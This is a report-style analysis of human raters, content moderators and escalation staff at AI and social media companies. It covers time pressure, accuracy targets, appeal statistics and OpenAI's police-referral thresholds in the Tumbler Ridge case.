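AWU-CWA and TechEquity report that 87% of survey respondents regularly received tasks they had not been adequately trained for, but that figure seems to include everyone who did not answer "never". A smaller but still high share, 46%, said it happened several times a week or more.

Raters can also risk losing work by refusing disturbing material. Most respondents whose employers asked them to sign a consent form for such content said they could opt out or change projects, but 11% said they would lose their jobs. A Telus rater who had watched videos of people dying thought opting out might mean having no work at all. The people who judge violent content may therefore be those who most need the income.

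### Settling disagreements between raters

When two GlobalLogic raters gave different answers, they sometimes had to hold a consensus meeting. One rater told *The Guardian* that in practice the more forceful person got the other to change the rating.

These meetings resemble the peer review among food inspectors in King County, except that the inspectors' disagreements helped clarify the rules. Changing a rating to match a colleague's removes the disagreement from the data, and the next pair of raters may have the same argument.

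Whether a meeting improves the ratings depends on why people give way. Take two raters who each judge correctly 70% of the time, independently of one another. They will both be right on 49% of items, both wrong on 9%, and divided on the other 42%. If the more forceful rater always wins, and forceful people are no more accurate than others, half of the divided cases end correctly:

49% + 0.5 × 42% = 70%

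The company has paid for two raters and a meeting but gets the accuracy of one rater. If the rater who is right wins 80% of the arguments, accuracy rises to 82.6%. The final record shows perfect agreement in both cases, so a manager who looked only at agreement could not tell whether the raters had a useful discussion or one bullied the other.

Only one worker described the meetings this way, and other teams may have run them better. A company could check by keeping each rater's original answer and having an expert judge a sample of the changes.

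GlobalLogic also seems to have discouraged less formal discussion. Fraizer (2025), in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union*, reports that its content moderators could no longer ask each other too many questions, even though they had to maintain 97% accuracy. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas separately told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about a 97% target, and said the documents behind it didn't cover the range of answers that raters saw. The target also works only if the answer key is almost flawless. If the key is wrong on 4% of test items, a rater who judges every item correctly will score 96% and miss the target.

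Zacka described colleagues helping each other with vague rules. A rater who cannot ask a colleague has to guess what whoever wrote the answer key wanted. Guessing may produce the required score, but the company learns little from it about where the guideline is unclear.

Workers can also find it hard to challenge a score. A former Outlier worker with business expertise said that a reviewer without it had marked down one of their answers. When workers appealed, managers often told them to raise their average by completing more good tasks. Another worker lost access to work for three months after what looked like an automated flag, and returned only because a friendly manager intervened. In the survey, 31% of respondents had been suspended, usually without pay. Workers who fear losing their income this way have good reason to give the expected answer.

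### Raters who ask a chatbot

Some raters use another AI system to make their judgements. In September 2026, Cox reported on contractors for OpenAI who had lost their jobs for this. One contractor said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". Another admitted to using AI and showed Cox a termination letter about the "authenticity" of their work. They had wanted "a little boost" and got no joy from the job.

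That explanation doesn't mention a deadline. Raters may use a chatbot to cope with too little time, but they may also use it because they are bored or want to earn the same money with less effort. Lipsky's theory predicts that more time would reduce chatbot use only in the first case.

When contractors consult a chatbot, their ratings can reflect its values instead of their own. OpenAI pays contractors for human judgement, and a chatbot's answers may reflect different priorities, as GPT-4o's did in the comparison by Buyl and colleagues. If many contractors consult the same model, their errors will also tend to match, so their answers will look reliable when compared.

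OpenAI's projects employ other contractors to catch those who use AI to do their work. According to an internal document that Cox obtained, these checkers may not use AI themselves, even for grammar or translation. They also may not use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable. They have to rely on their own reading: "Judge the overall pattern, not one clue." The signs include repeated words, punctuation typical of AI and unusually fast work. The checkers have a good deal of discretion, and a colleague's job may depend on how they use it.

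Speed is an unreliable sign that a rater used AI when the project also rewards speed. A rater who has learned to work fast, or who writes in a tidy style, could appear to have used it. In Slack channels where contractors seek advice from each other, people often post an example and ask whether it is AI. "Usually the answer is yes," one contractor told Cox, but nobody in the channel can verify it.

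Even fairly good checkers would accuse many innocent raters. If 100 of 1,000 raters used AI, a checker who caught 80% of them and wrongly suspected 5% of the others would flag 80 AI users and 45 honest raters, so more than a third of those flagged would have done nothing wrong. These rates are invented, and the real ones might be better or worse.

The checkers also have orders not to tell raters why they suspect them of using AI, since that would make AI use easier to hide. This is a reasonable defense against cheating, but it also means that an honest rater doesn't know what to dispute.

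Mercor, the labor platform that had employed two of Cox's sources, replied that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects. It said it invests heavily in detecting misuse and immediately removes people once it confirms a case. The company did not tell Cox how many people it had removed or how often it had cleared someone.

Google's raters have described the opposite instruction. Andrew Lauzon, a GlobalLogic super rater and union member, told the media outlet More Perfect Union that when raters did not know something, managers told them to ask Gemini and move on after five minutes, because an hour of independent research would mean fewer data points. By his account this shortcut was policy, but it is a poor way to find Gemini's mistakes, because Gemini may repeat an error when the rater asks about it.

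Platform workers have found other ways around the controls. Aapti Institute and GIZ cite earlier research on a worker who faced removal from a platform and kept working through family members' accounts. If a company sent the same item to two of those accounts, it would mistake one person's repeated opinion for agreement between two people.

### Choosing at random or picking the worst

A fourth person who spoke to Cox, a contractor who had worked for various AI companies, no longer tried to give good ratings. The contractor either chose answers at random or picked the worst one, to sabotage the training.

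Choosing answers at random could be an extreme form of what Tummers and colleagues call moving away from clients. Deliberate sabotage doesn't fit that category, because finding the worst answer takes some attention. Sabotage is closer to the resistance of the Boston housing staff. Giving this contractor more time and a clearer guideline would probably not help.

The contractor was unsure how much difference it made, since hundreds of other people were rating too. For one person, the doubt is justified. Take a pair of answers where 75% of conscientious raters prefer A:

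| Raters in the pool | Recorded preference for A | A's lead in the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| All conscientious | 75% | 1.10 |
| 10% choose at random | 72.5% | 0.97 |
| 10% choose the answer they think is worse | 70% | 0.85 |

A saboteur does twice as much damage as someone who chooses at random, but one saboteur among 300 raters would move the recorded preference by less than 0.2 percentage points. Reversing the result would take many saboteurs, and a shortcut that most raters share is a greater danger. But on a small project where two or three people judge each item, one saboteur could ruin many labels.

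It is also surprising that this worked for long, because someone who picks the worse of two answers should fail nearly every gold question, and someone who guesses should fail about half. Either the projects checked very little or the contractor did this less often than the interview suggests, and Cox's article doesn't include enough detail to tell which.

### Who is able to speak

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who took some risk to describe their work, which affects what outsiders hear. Cox granted the OpenAI contractors anonymity because they did not have permission to talk to the press. AWU-CWA and TechEquity also kept most of their interviewees anonymous, and they ask companies to stop using confidentiality agreements that prevent workers from raising concerns. Of the 63 workers who answered Pidoux and colleagues about problems at work, 42 mentioned strict confidentiality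 agreements and 52 feared reprisals for speaking up.

A dispute at GlobalLogic gives some support to that fear. In early 2025 Ricardo Levario, one of its first super raters, circulated a union survey about pay and conditions. GlobalLogic then restricted what its workers could discuss on its online social channels, and soon afterwards dismissed him. Eidelson (2025) reports in *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges* that the Alphabet Workers Union filed a federal complaint accusing the company of illegally suppressing talk about wages. In a recording the union shared, a manager encourages staff to post memes and jokes but describes pay and benefits as "more of a one-on-one thing".

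The recording is good evidence of the restriction, but the claim that GlobalLogic fired Levario for raising the issue of pay remains an allegation. GlobalLogic declined to comment to Fraizer. Google said that the workers were employed by Hitachi, GlobalLogic's parent company, and that Hitachi was therefore responsible for their conditions. Google also told Eidelson that it audits suppliers against its code of conduct. Its reply about employment leaves unclear who decides how many minutes a rating should take, since the vendor runs the timer and Google pays for the result.

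The surveys have a related weakness. Worker groups helped distribute them, and people with complaints are more likely to join such groups and to answer their questions. AWU-CWA and TechEquity tested their questionnaire on union members, then posted it on social media and passed it through worker networks. The African Content Moderators Union distributed the survey by Pidoux and colleagues, and five of the paper's authors belong to the union. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) describes a survey of 134 Kenyan data workers who had joined a channel run by a workers' collective.

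Who chose to respond matters more than the small samples. With 110 answers, chance could move a percentage by about nine points either way. But if raters who find the time too short are three times as likely to respond as those who don't, a survey result of 55% would mean that only 29% of the workforce finds the time too short. Fear could cause the opposite error by keeping the most vulnerable workers from responding. Of the 81 people in the African survey, 67 were unemployed when they answered. They risked less by answering, but some were describing jobs they had left years before.

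Unions wrote these reports, which is a reason to check the numbers but not to dismiss them. The American report contains a few slips, such as calling 31% "nearly a quarter". Pidoux and colleagues say their survey is exploratory and does not represent all African data workers. Their separate map of the industry lists one outsourcing firm as having more than three million employees, which can't be right. But the unions reached workers whom academics and journalists might not have found, and most companies publish nothing comparable.

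The best-supported findings, such as the skip rule, the instructions for catching AI use and the manager's remarks about pay, come from documents or recordings. Workers at several vendors independently described the pressure to hurry. The accounts of the consensus meetings and the sabotage each come from one person.

### Google's reply about its models

According to Tangermann, a Google spokesperson told *The Guardian* that quality raters' outside feedback helps measure how well its systems work, but that the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms or models".

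If so, the earlier calculations about reward models would not apply to those ratings. The raters could still influence the model indirectly. When Google tests two versions of a model and releases the one that raters prefer, a shared habit of rewarding fluent answers affects which version the public gets, even if no rating enters the training data.

Google's reply also may not cover everyone. Google used the term "quality raters", which may refer to a different job from Levario's. According to Fraizer, Levario's work included rewriting AI responses and drafting detailed instructions that Google used to train its products, which is hard to describe as only measurement. The connection is clearer at OpenAI, where the review teams that Cox described are meant to improve ChatGPT's replies.

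None of these sources measured a change in a model. That would require having unhurried experts re-judge answers that raters had judged under the 30-minute and 15-minute timers, then training or selecting a model on each set. Google and its vendors are best placed to do this. If GlobalLogic shortened the timer for some teams before others, its records may already contain a natural experiment similar to the one at the patent office.

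## Studies of content moderation teams

Social media companies paid people to enforce written rules at high volume long before AI companies did. Researchers have interviewed moderators and the people who manage them, and the European Union now requires large platforms to publish figures on staff, errors and appeals. Outsiders can therefore see roughly how often platforms reverse their decisions, but they can't see this for projects in which people rate chatbot answers.

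### From a flag to an accuracy score

An Australian user might affectionately insult a friend under a photo with a word that many Americans find deeply offensive. Sarah Gilbert, a Cornell University researcher who also moderates an online community, has given this word as an example of a case that moderators sometimes can't settle.

The comment can reach a reviewer when another user reports it or when a classifier, a model trained to spot violations, flags it. Halevy, Canton-Ferrer and colleagues (2020), in *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks*, describe the usual workflow, drawing on their experience at Facebook. If the classifier's confidence is very high, it may remove the comment immediately. If its confidence is lower, it sends the comment to reviewers, and the platform may show it to fewer people in the meantime. Halevy and colleagues want classifiers to flag too much rather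 than too little, since people make the final decision. Reviewers are therefore likely to see many harmless posts.

Software also sets the order in which reviewers see posts. According to Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), the company prioritizes posts that are severe, spreading quickly or likely to break a rule, so an insult between friends may wait longer for review. When a reviewer opens the post, a tool may highlight the insulting word and explain its meaning.

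Reviewers have seconds, or at most a few minutes, to decide whether to remove a comment. Those who choose removal also record a decision code, which identifies the policy the comment broke, such as the one on bullying. In the workflow that Halevy and colleagues describe, the platform removes the comment if several reviewers agree, and the user can appeal.

Meta audits random samples of decisions and compares them with its "expectations for policy enforcement". Where employers score individual reviewers, a reviewer's accuracy score is the share of their sampled decisions that match the auditor's. Meta also trains its classifiers on the decision codes, so reviewers' habits can pass into the classifiers, much as raters' habits pass into a reward model.

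### The gap between policy and protocol

Much of the research on content moderators starts with Sarah T. Roberts, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, who called the work "commercial content moderation" and wrote about it in her 2019 book *Behind the Screen*. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) draws on Roberts to describe a typical moderator, who reviews hundreds of posts a day for low pay and must memorize complicated policies that often change.

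Roberts and others had mostly studied outsourced moderators. Blackwell wanted to include the people who write the policies, build the tools and manage the teams. In June and July 2022, Blackwell held six online workshops with 33 people, from part-time moderators to corporate vice presidents. The participants included Roberts, and nine of them had moderated content themselves, for pay or as volunteers.

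Few workshop participants came from the outsourced workforce, and Blackwell, who had worked at Facebook and Twitter, first approached industry participants through existing contacts. The workshops are therefore better evidence of how companies pass rules down than of what reviewers do with them. They also took place before Elon Musk bought Twitter and before Meta cut back its automated detection in 2025.

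One participant, an anonymous researcher, described "the gap between policy and protocol". A policy states what the platform considers harmful, and a protocol turns this into steps that a large review team can follow consistently. The protocol may not capture all of the policy's intent. In the Australian example, the policy may be meant to stop people humiliating each other, but under the protocol reviewers check only whether the comment contains a listed word and addresses a particular person. They will therefore remove a joke that meets both conditions even if it humiliated nobody.

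Reviewers keep some discretion. A data science manager at Twitter said that the hardest cases go to people because algorithms can't detect them properly, and that these cases involve "a lot of subjectivity and interpretation of guidelines". This fits Pääkkönen and colleagues' account of where discretion remains after automation.

Executives have discretion too. Mark Handel of Meta and Del Harvey, a former Twitter vice president, included "random issues encountered by friends of the C-suite" in their diagram of how moderation works. A complaint from an executive's friend can get attention that an ordinary user's report would not.

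Information travels less easily from reviewers up to the client. Roberts said that employees at outsourcing firms did not seem free to speak during visits from the client. They also might not understand what the people building their tools were asking, because each of them saw only a small part of the process. Anne Disabato, a former product manager at Facebook and Twitter, said that Facebook staff neglected their work with the outsourcing sites because performance reviews rewarded new features. Lipsky described front-line workers responding to measurement in the same way.

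Participants disagreed about how much additional spending would help. Several wanted companies to invest more, but Matthew Katsaros, who had worked at both companies, pointed out that Facebook had spent billions and employed tens of thousands of people without any clear improvement. Casey Fiesler, a professor at the University of Colorado Boulder, thought that even unlimited staff could not resolve conflicts of values. These are opinions, and nobody knows how Facebook would have looked with fewer reviewers. Katsaros's and Fiesler's views resemble Lipsky's doubt that hiring alone would change how an agency treats people.

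### Predicting the auditor's answer

An accuracy score rewards reviewers for agreeing with the auditor. On easy posts, this is the same as judging the content correctly, but on ambiguous ones it may not be.

Suppose a tenth of a reviewer's cases resemble the Australian insult. The reviewer thinks these comments are harmless, but the auditor follows the word list and wants them removed 80% of the time. They agree about everything else. The reviewer's score then depends on what they do with the ambiguous cases:

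score for leaving them up = 90% + (10% × 20%) = 92%

score for removing them = 90% + (10% × 80%) = 98%

If the target is 97%, as it was at GlobalLogic, the reviewer can meet it only by removing comments they believe are harmless. The company will see a higher score and may conclude that the reviewer has improved.

That conclusion could be right, since part of learning the job is learning to predict an auditor who knows how the company interprets the rules. Predicting the auditor becomes a problem when the auditor lacks context the reviewer has, or is also guessing what someone higher up wants.

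Chance adds to the pressure. If an auditor checks 50 decisions a week, a reviewer who agrees with the auditor 97% of the time in the long run will still miss the target in about 44% of weeks.

People who know the industry say that reviewers respond to such targets. Roberts told the workshop that productivity and accuracy metrics can produce "different types of shortcuts that eventually cause flaws in the system". Jan Smole, who had worked at Facebook and TikTok, said that moderators "game the system" to meet productivity targets and that this leads to mistakes. Blackwell adds that moderators who take longer over an ambiguous post may hurt their performance figures.

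The penalties can be severe. A participant in the consultations by Aapti Institute and GIZ said workers were not allowed to make even one mistake. Some employers also discipline whole teams for missing team targets, so a reviewer who insists on an unusual reading may cause trouble for colleagues.

This is fairly weak evidence that reviewers replace their own judgement with a prediction of the auditor's. Smole discussed speed, Roberts did not say which shortcuts reviewers take, and neither compared the same people working with and without a score. The veterans' board is a better-documented case of an accuracy rate undermining quality control, but the rate there was the organization's and the problem was with the checkers.

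A platform could test the claim by telling reviewers in advance that some randomly chosen decisions won't count toward their scores. If reviewers judge ambiguous posts differently in those cases, scoring has been influencing their judgments. If only their speed changes, the main problem is probably the time limit.

### Reviewers per language

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online services in the EU to publish data on their moderation at least once a year, and the largest platforms to do so twice a year. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) describes a common template that platforms have begun to use. The law sets no minimum number of reviewers, and Virkkunen (2025) confirmed in *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission* that it has no specific rules about moderation resources,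 although platforms must enforce their own rules diligently, objectively and proportionately.

Meta's figures for January to June 2025 vary widely by language. The reviewers below work on both Facebook and Instagram, but the reversal rates cover only Facebook posts that software acted on.

| Language | Reviewers | Automated decisions that Meta later reversed |
|---|---|---|
| German | 635 | 18.5% |
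| French | 606 | 15.7% |
| Italian | 343 | 23.1% |
| English | 310 | 10.7% |
| Polish | 135 | 9.7% |
| Romanian | 84 | 6.0% |
| Latvian | 3 | 10.2% |
| Estonian | 3 | 6.4% |
| Maltese | 1 | 24.7% |
| Irish | 0 | 6.3% |

Meta had one German-language reviewer for about every 52,000 Facebook users in Germany, but one Latvian-language reviewer for about every 367,000 in Latvia. The comparison is rough because languages don't follow national borders. Meta also had about 4,600 reviewers worldwide for content that can be reviewed without knowing a particular language, such as nudity.

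Languages with more reviewers did not have consistently lower reversal rates. The rate for Irish, which had no dedicated reviewers, was about a third of the rate for German. The software may handle Irish posts well, but a low rate could also mean that few users appeal or that nobody at Meta can recognize the mistakes. Meta warns that some errors are never reversed and that some reversals do not correct an error.

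Meta's headline reversal rate for Facebook and Instagram together, 4.1%, is lower than the rate for any of the 24 languages. It covers everything the software acted on, perhaps including the 105 million Facebook accounts it closed in those six months, while the language rates cover only posts. The headline rate is therefore a misleading guide to posts in Italian.

TikTok has been cutting its EU moderation staff. It had 6,354 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2024, with none dedicated to Maltese or Irish, according to *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight* (Kroet, 2024). By the first half of 2026 it had 3,738, and software made 94.1% of removals, according to *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (Shopifreaks, 2026).

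The remaining moderators may have less time for each post, or software may be sending them fewer posts. To find out, researchers would need to know how many posts moderators reviewed, including those they left up. Meta's report also omits this number, so these figures don't measure caseload pressure, the condition that matters most to Lipsky's theory.

### Decisions reversed on appeal

Users in the EU have appealed 165 million moderation decisions since the Digital Services Act began to apply, and platforms have reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission. In the first half of 2025, 99% of moderation decisions enforced the platforms' own terms rather than the law. Most of these decisions are therefore like those of an AI company's reviewers, who enforce rules that their employer can change.

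Facebook removed 23.8 million posts in the EU in those six months. It received 2.25 million appeals against removals and restored about 786,000 posts, or 35% of the number appealed. The share of removals that were wrong is probably between 3.3%, if users appealed every mistaken removal, and 35%, if unappealed removals were wrong as often as appealed ones. Both estimates assume that Facebook restored a post only when its removal was a mistake, and some appeals concern removals from earlier periods.

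Success on appeal varied widely with the reason for the removal:

| Reason for removal | Removals made by software | Posts restored, as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 91% | 94% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 94% | 55% |
| Spam | 99% | 27% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15% | 17% |
| Violence and incitement | 11% | 16% |
| Hateful conduct | 49% | 12% |

Appeals tended to succeed more often in categories where software had made most of the removals. This may be because people make fewer mistakes than software. But in categories where people made most of the removals, such as bullying, whoever hears an appeal probably uses the same rulebook as the first reviewer and may repeat that reviewer's misreading. A low reversal rate in those categories is therefore weaker evidence of good judgement than it looks.

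Users can also take a dispute outside the company. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes an independent body, certified under the DSA, that hears challenges to decisions by Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and three other platforms. Euronews (2026) reported that the centre received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026. The centre reviewed 1,400 decisions to leave up content reported as hate speech and overturned 70% of them.

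Facebook rarely reaches that conclusion itself. In the first half of 2025, it removed content in only about 10% of appeals against its decisions to leave posts up. The two figures cover different cases, because the 10% includes every kind of violation and people who go to an outside body are probably unusually determined or have unusually strong cases. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that platforms and outsiders interpret the same hate speech policies differently.

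### From an error rate to a daily number

An error rate of 2% or 3% sounds low, but platforms make so many decisions that it can still produce thousands of mistakes a day. Social Media Today reported that TikTok removed 112 million items in the second half of 2025. Software made 93.8% of those removals, and TikTok judged 97.6% of the automated removals to be correct. The number of mistakes follows from three steps:

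112 million × 93.8% ≈ 105 million automated removals

105 million × 2.4% ≈ 2.5 million wrong removals

2.5 million ÷ 184 days ≈ 13,700 wrong removals a day

The 13,700 mistakes a day amount to about one for every 13,000 of the 178 million monthly users in the EU, so most people will rarely experience one. But if 30% of appeals succeeded, as they have across platforms, moderators would have to hear about 46,000 appeals a day to correct every mistake.

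The calculation covers only content that TikTok should have left up. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares eight platforms' reports for the same six months. The reports include three measures of error. Precision is the share of removals that were correct, and TikTok's was the 97.6% used above. Recall is the share of violations that the system caught. Accuracy is the share of all decisions, including decisions to leave content up, that were correct.

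Facebook reported an accuracy of 100%, a precision of 96% and a recall of only 52%. Accuracy can be this high despite the low recall because violations are rare. Suppose a million posts contain 100 violations, and software removes 54 posts, 52 of them correctly. It misses 48 violations and wrongly removes 2 posts, which makes 50 mistakes in a million decisions. Its accuracy is therefore 99.995%, which rounds to 100%.

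Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) uses a similarly large denominator, putting mistaken removals at less than 0.1% of all content. If a platform removes 1% of posts and 5% of those removals are wrong, mistaken removals make up 0.05% of all posts. The 5% figure would be more informative to someone whose post was removed.

Recall can mislead too. TikTok reported a recall of 93.8%, almost exactly the result of assuming that the only violations the software missed were the posts that people removed. If TikTok calculated it that way, the figure omits violations that nobody found.

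Trujillo and colleagues advise caution with all these reports. TikTok reported taking 259 million actions on its own initiative to enforce its terms, but the EU's database of individual decisions contains 169 million. X listed slightly more English-speaking moderators than moderators in total. The estimate of 13,700 mistakes a day therefore gives a reasonable idea of the scale, but the actual number could be quite different.

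### Whether detailed rulebooks leave any discretion

A reviewer with a long rulebook, a few seconds per post and a strict accuracy target may seem to have almost no discretion. On this view, drift comes from the people who write the rules, and studying reviewers' values or coping habits is a distraction.

Some comments from Blackwell's participants support this. Smole complained of a "super granular policy that dances around the issues", and policy and protocol already differ before any reviewer sees a post. Disabato, who had worked on escalations, recalled foreign governments asking for the removal of "fake accounts" that were really accounts critical of them. Leadership sometimes told staff to comply, though the staff knew the accounts were not fake. The written rule did not change, and the people applying it had little say.

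But long rulebooks do not remove discretion entirely. Like Lipsky's caseworkers, a moderator may have to choose which of several rules to apply. Rules also can't settle whether an insult is friendly. When a case depends on the meaning of a Maltese phrase, Meta's only Maltese reviewer may have more discretion than the rulebook appears to allow, because few colleagues could check the interpretation. Zhao and Zhang describe moderators on Chinese platforms as having "bounded discretion", which seems a fair description here too. Rule-writers probably determine most routine outcomes, while reviewers have more influence over the ambiguous cases that software leaves to them.

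A company could investigate where its own drift comes from by giving the same posts to several reviewers, and then to outsiders who know only the published policy:

| Source of drift | Reviewers compared with each other | Audit score | Outsiders applying the published policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The protocol departs from the policy | Mostly agree | High | Often disagree with reviewers |
| Reviewers apply their own values | Often disagree | Lower | Disagree with some reviewers more than others |
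| Reviewers predict a mistaken auditor | Mostly agree | High | Often disagree with reviewers |

The Appeals Centre's decisions on hate speech could fit any of these rows, because the published figures don't include how often reviewers agreed with each other or what the auditors thought. To tell a faulty protocol from reviewers who are predicting what a mistaken auditor will decide, a company would also need the reviewers' decisions on posts they knew would not affect their scores.

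## Case reports on escalation decisions

Escalation staff at an AI company can cut someone off from a service, alert a relative or report the person to the police. They can do serious harm by acting unnecessarily or by failing to act when needed, whereas a moderator's mistake usually means the user loses one post. The little public evidence about how escalation staff decide consists mainly of OpenAI's published rules, a few counts, and one case in which staff considered warning the Canadian police about a user who later carried out a mass shooting.

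### Two questions about one conversation

Suppose a user writes angrily about a colleague for a week and then starts asking about guns. OpenAI's detection software, which includes classifiers, blocklists and reasoning models, flags the account. A reviewer then has to decide whether the user broke the rules and whether anybody is in danger.

OpenAI wrote in April 2026 that most enforcement, including bans for violence, stays between the company and the user. When it bans someone, it may also ban that person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Only "a limited subset of cases" gets a fuller investigation, and mental health and behavioral experts help with the difficult ones.

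OpenAI has since added some milder steps. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reported in October that ChatGPT would soon be able to end a chat automatically if the user seemed fixated on violence. If it ends several of a user's chats, OpenAI may pause the account. Since July, parents with linked accounts have received an alert when OpenAI deactivates a teenager's account over violence.

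Escalation staff do work similar to that of the child-abuse call screeners in Allegheny County, but they rely mostly on what the user typed, whereas the screeners could look up a family's history in public records.

### OpenAI's published thresholds

OpenAI has published different standards for threats to other people and for self-harm, and has changed both.

| Published | Risk | Standard | Who may hear about it |
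|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Harm to others | An imminent threat of serious physical harm | Police |
| August 2025 | Self-harm | No referral to police | The user sees helplines |
| April 2026 | Harm to others | An imminent and credible risk of harm, even if the user has not mentioned a target, means or time | Police |
| May 2026 | Self-harm, for adults who opt in | A conversation that may indicate a serious safety concern | A person the user has chosen |

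In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it "may refer" an imminent threat to the police. By April 2026 the wording had become "we notify law enforcement". The new wording seems to require staff to report any threat they find imminent and credible. But the criteria for finding one had become more flexible, so staff have more discretion at the earlier step of deciding whether a case qualifies.

The 2025 announcement made many users angry. Al-Sibai reported in *Futurism* that people objected to OpenAI scanning their conversations and passing some of them to the police. OpenAI cited privacy as its reason for not referring self-harm cases to the police.

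OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult user nominate a friend or relative as a contact. If software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify this person. A small team then reviews the situation, aiming to finish in under an hour. If the reviewers are concerned, the contact gets a short message that self-harm came up, which doesn't include any of the conversation.

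The lower standard for these messages makes sense because a mistaken one may lead to an awkward phone call, while a mistaken report to the police may lead to an arrest.

Governments can also approach the company first. OpenAI's law enforcement policy (2025) allows emergency disclosure when there is a danger of death or serious physical injury. OpenAI received ten emergency requests in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to one, according to its *Government requests for user data*. These figures don't include referrals that OpenAI's staff started.

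### The Tumbler Ridge account

Over several days in June 2025, a teenager named Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT. The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago* reported that OpenAI's systems flagged the account for "furtherance of violent activities". Human reviewers then considered whether the account had broken the rules and whether to tell the police.

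OpenAI banned the account. According to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation that other outlets summarized, about a dozen employees discussed alerting the Canadian police, and some of them thought the posts pointed to real violence. The company did not refer the case to the police.

The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that Van Rootselaar killed eight people and injured 27 in an attack on a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the attack, according to MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

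Accounts differ on who made the decision in June. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, management decided against a referral. Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town OpenAI failed to alert police* (2026) instead attributes the decision to the group of staff who debated it. Plaintiffs suing OpenAI allege that the global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, blocked recommendations to alert the police (Bond, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). OpenAI denies this.

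Who made the decision matters for applying Lipsky's theory. If the reviewers decided that the posts fell short of the standard, they exercised the front-line discretion he described. If they recommended a referral and an executive refused, the reviewers and their managers applied the standard differently, and better training for the reviewers would not have changed the outcome.

The threshold for referral is also a little unclear. The Decoder reported a spokesperson as saying that the activity did not meet the threshold of a "credible and imminent risk", while The Standard quoted a "credible or imminent plan". If a case had to be both credible and imminent, a user who seemed dangerous but gave no date could fall short. If either was enough, staff must have thought the danger neither credible nor imminent. The difference may just be loose wording in a press statement, but reviewers applying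 the two versions would refer different people.

Lack of time doesn't seem to explain the decision. Lipsky's overloaded officials gave each case a minute or two, whereas here about a dozen people discussed one account. Lipsky's other condition, a rule too vague to settle the case, fits much better. The group had the kind of discussion Zacka recommends for difficult cases, and somebody still had to choose between two defensible readings of "imminent".

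### OpenAI's changes after the shooting

In a February 26 letter to Canada's minister for AI, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that staff had not identified "credible and imminent planning" in June. The letter said OpenAI had since brought in mental health, behavioral and law enforcement experts and made its criteria more flexible. It also said OpenAI would refer the same account if staff found it today.

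O'Leary also disclosed that the shooter had got around the ban with a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI's system for catching returning users missed. The company discovered the account only after the shooter's name became public. OpenAI promised to improve that system, set up direct contacts with the Canadian police and periodically reassess the thresholds that its software uses to detect violence.

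The statement that OpenAI would now refer the account is hard to evaluate, because the people who made it knew what had happened. A fairer test would mix the June conversations with others that OpenAI flagged for violence that month, and give them to reviewers who did not know the outcome. If the reviewers, using the new criteria, referred this account and three others, the criteria would look like a clear improvement, but that would be much less clear if they also referred three thousand others.

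The expert advice on the criteria began "several months" before O'Leary's letter, so OpenAI had apparently started to loosen them before the attack. If it had then reviewed the accounts it had already banned for violence, it might have referred this one in time. The letter doesn't mention any such review.

Even a referral might not have prevented the attack, since that would have depended on what the police found and what they could legally do. The case also came to public attention only because of how it ended. If staff had declined to refer a thousand similar accounts and the other 999 users never hurt anyone, nobody would have written about those decisions, though they are just as relevant to whether the standard was sensible. One case can show that staff had discretion, disagreed about how to use it and lost track of a banned user, but not how often they make the wrong decision.

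Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized to Tumbler Ridge in April. In September, British Columbia sued the company in California. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that, according to the province's attorney general, OpenAI had refused to give the government the shooter's conversations. Without them, outsiders can't judge whether the staff who wanted to call the police interpreted them better.

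### Why so many alarms are false

Serious attacks are so rare that even very good software and careful reviewers will mostly flag harmless people. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

O'Leary mentions "hundreds of millions of users", so suppose there are 500 million in one quarter. Suppose also that one in a million, or 500 users, is planning a serious attack and gives some sign of it to the chatbot. If the software flags 90% of them and 0.1% of everyone else, it flags 450 dangerous users and about 500,000 harmless ones. More than 99.9% of the flagged users are therefore harmless.

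Reviewers then read every flagged conversation. How many people they refer depends on where they set the threshold:

| Threshold | Dangerous users referred | Harmless users referred | Share of referrals that are right | Dangerous users not referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: refer 50% of flagged dangerous users, 0.1% of flagged harmless ones | 225 | 500 | 31% | 275 |
| Moderate: 80% and 1% | 360 | 5,000 | 6.7% | 140 |
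| Loose: 95% and 5% | about 428 | 25,000 | 1.7% | about 72 |

Moving from the moderate threshold to the loose one catches about 68 more dangerous users and reports 20,000 more harmless ones. That is worth doing only if catching one more dangerous user justifies almost 300 mistaken reports. Someone thinking of Tumbler Ridge might accept this, particularly if a report led only to a polite visit. But police who had to investigate 25,000 false reports in a quarter might give every report less attention, including the 428 correct ones.

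The table is based on a fixed level of reviewer skill. With more context or time, reviewers might refer both more dangerous users and fewer harmless ones, which changing the threshold cannot do.

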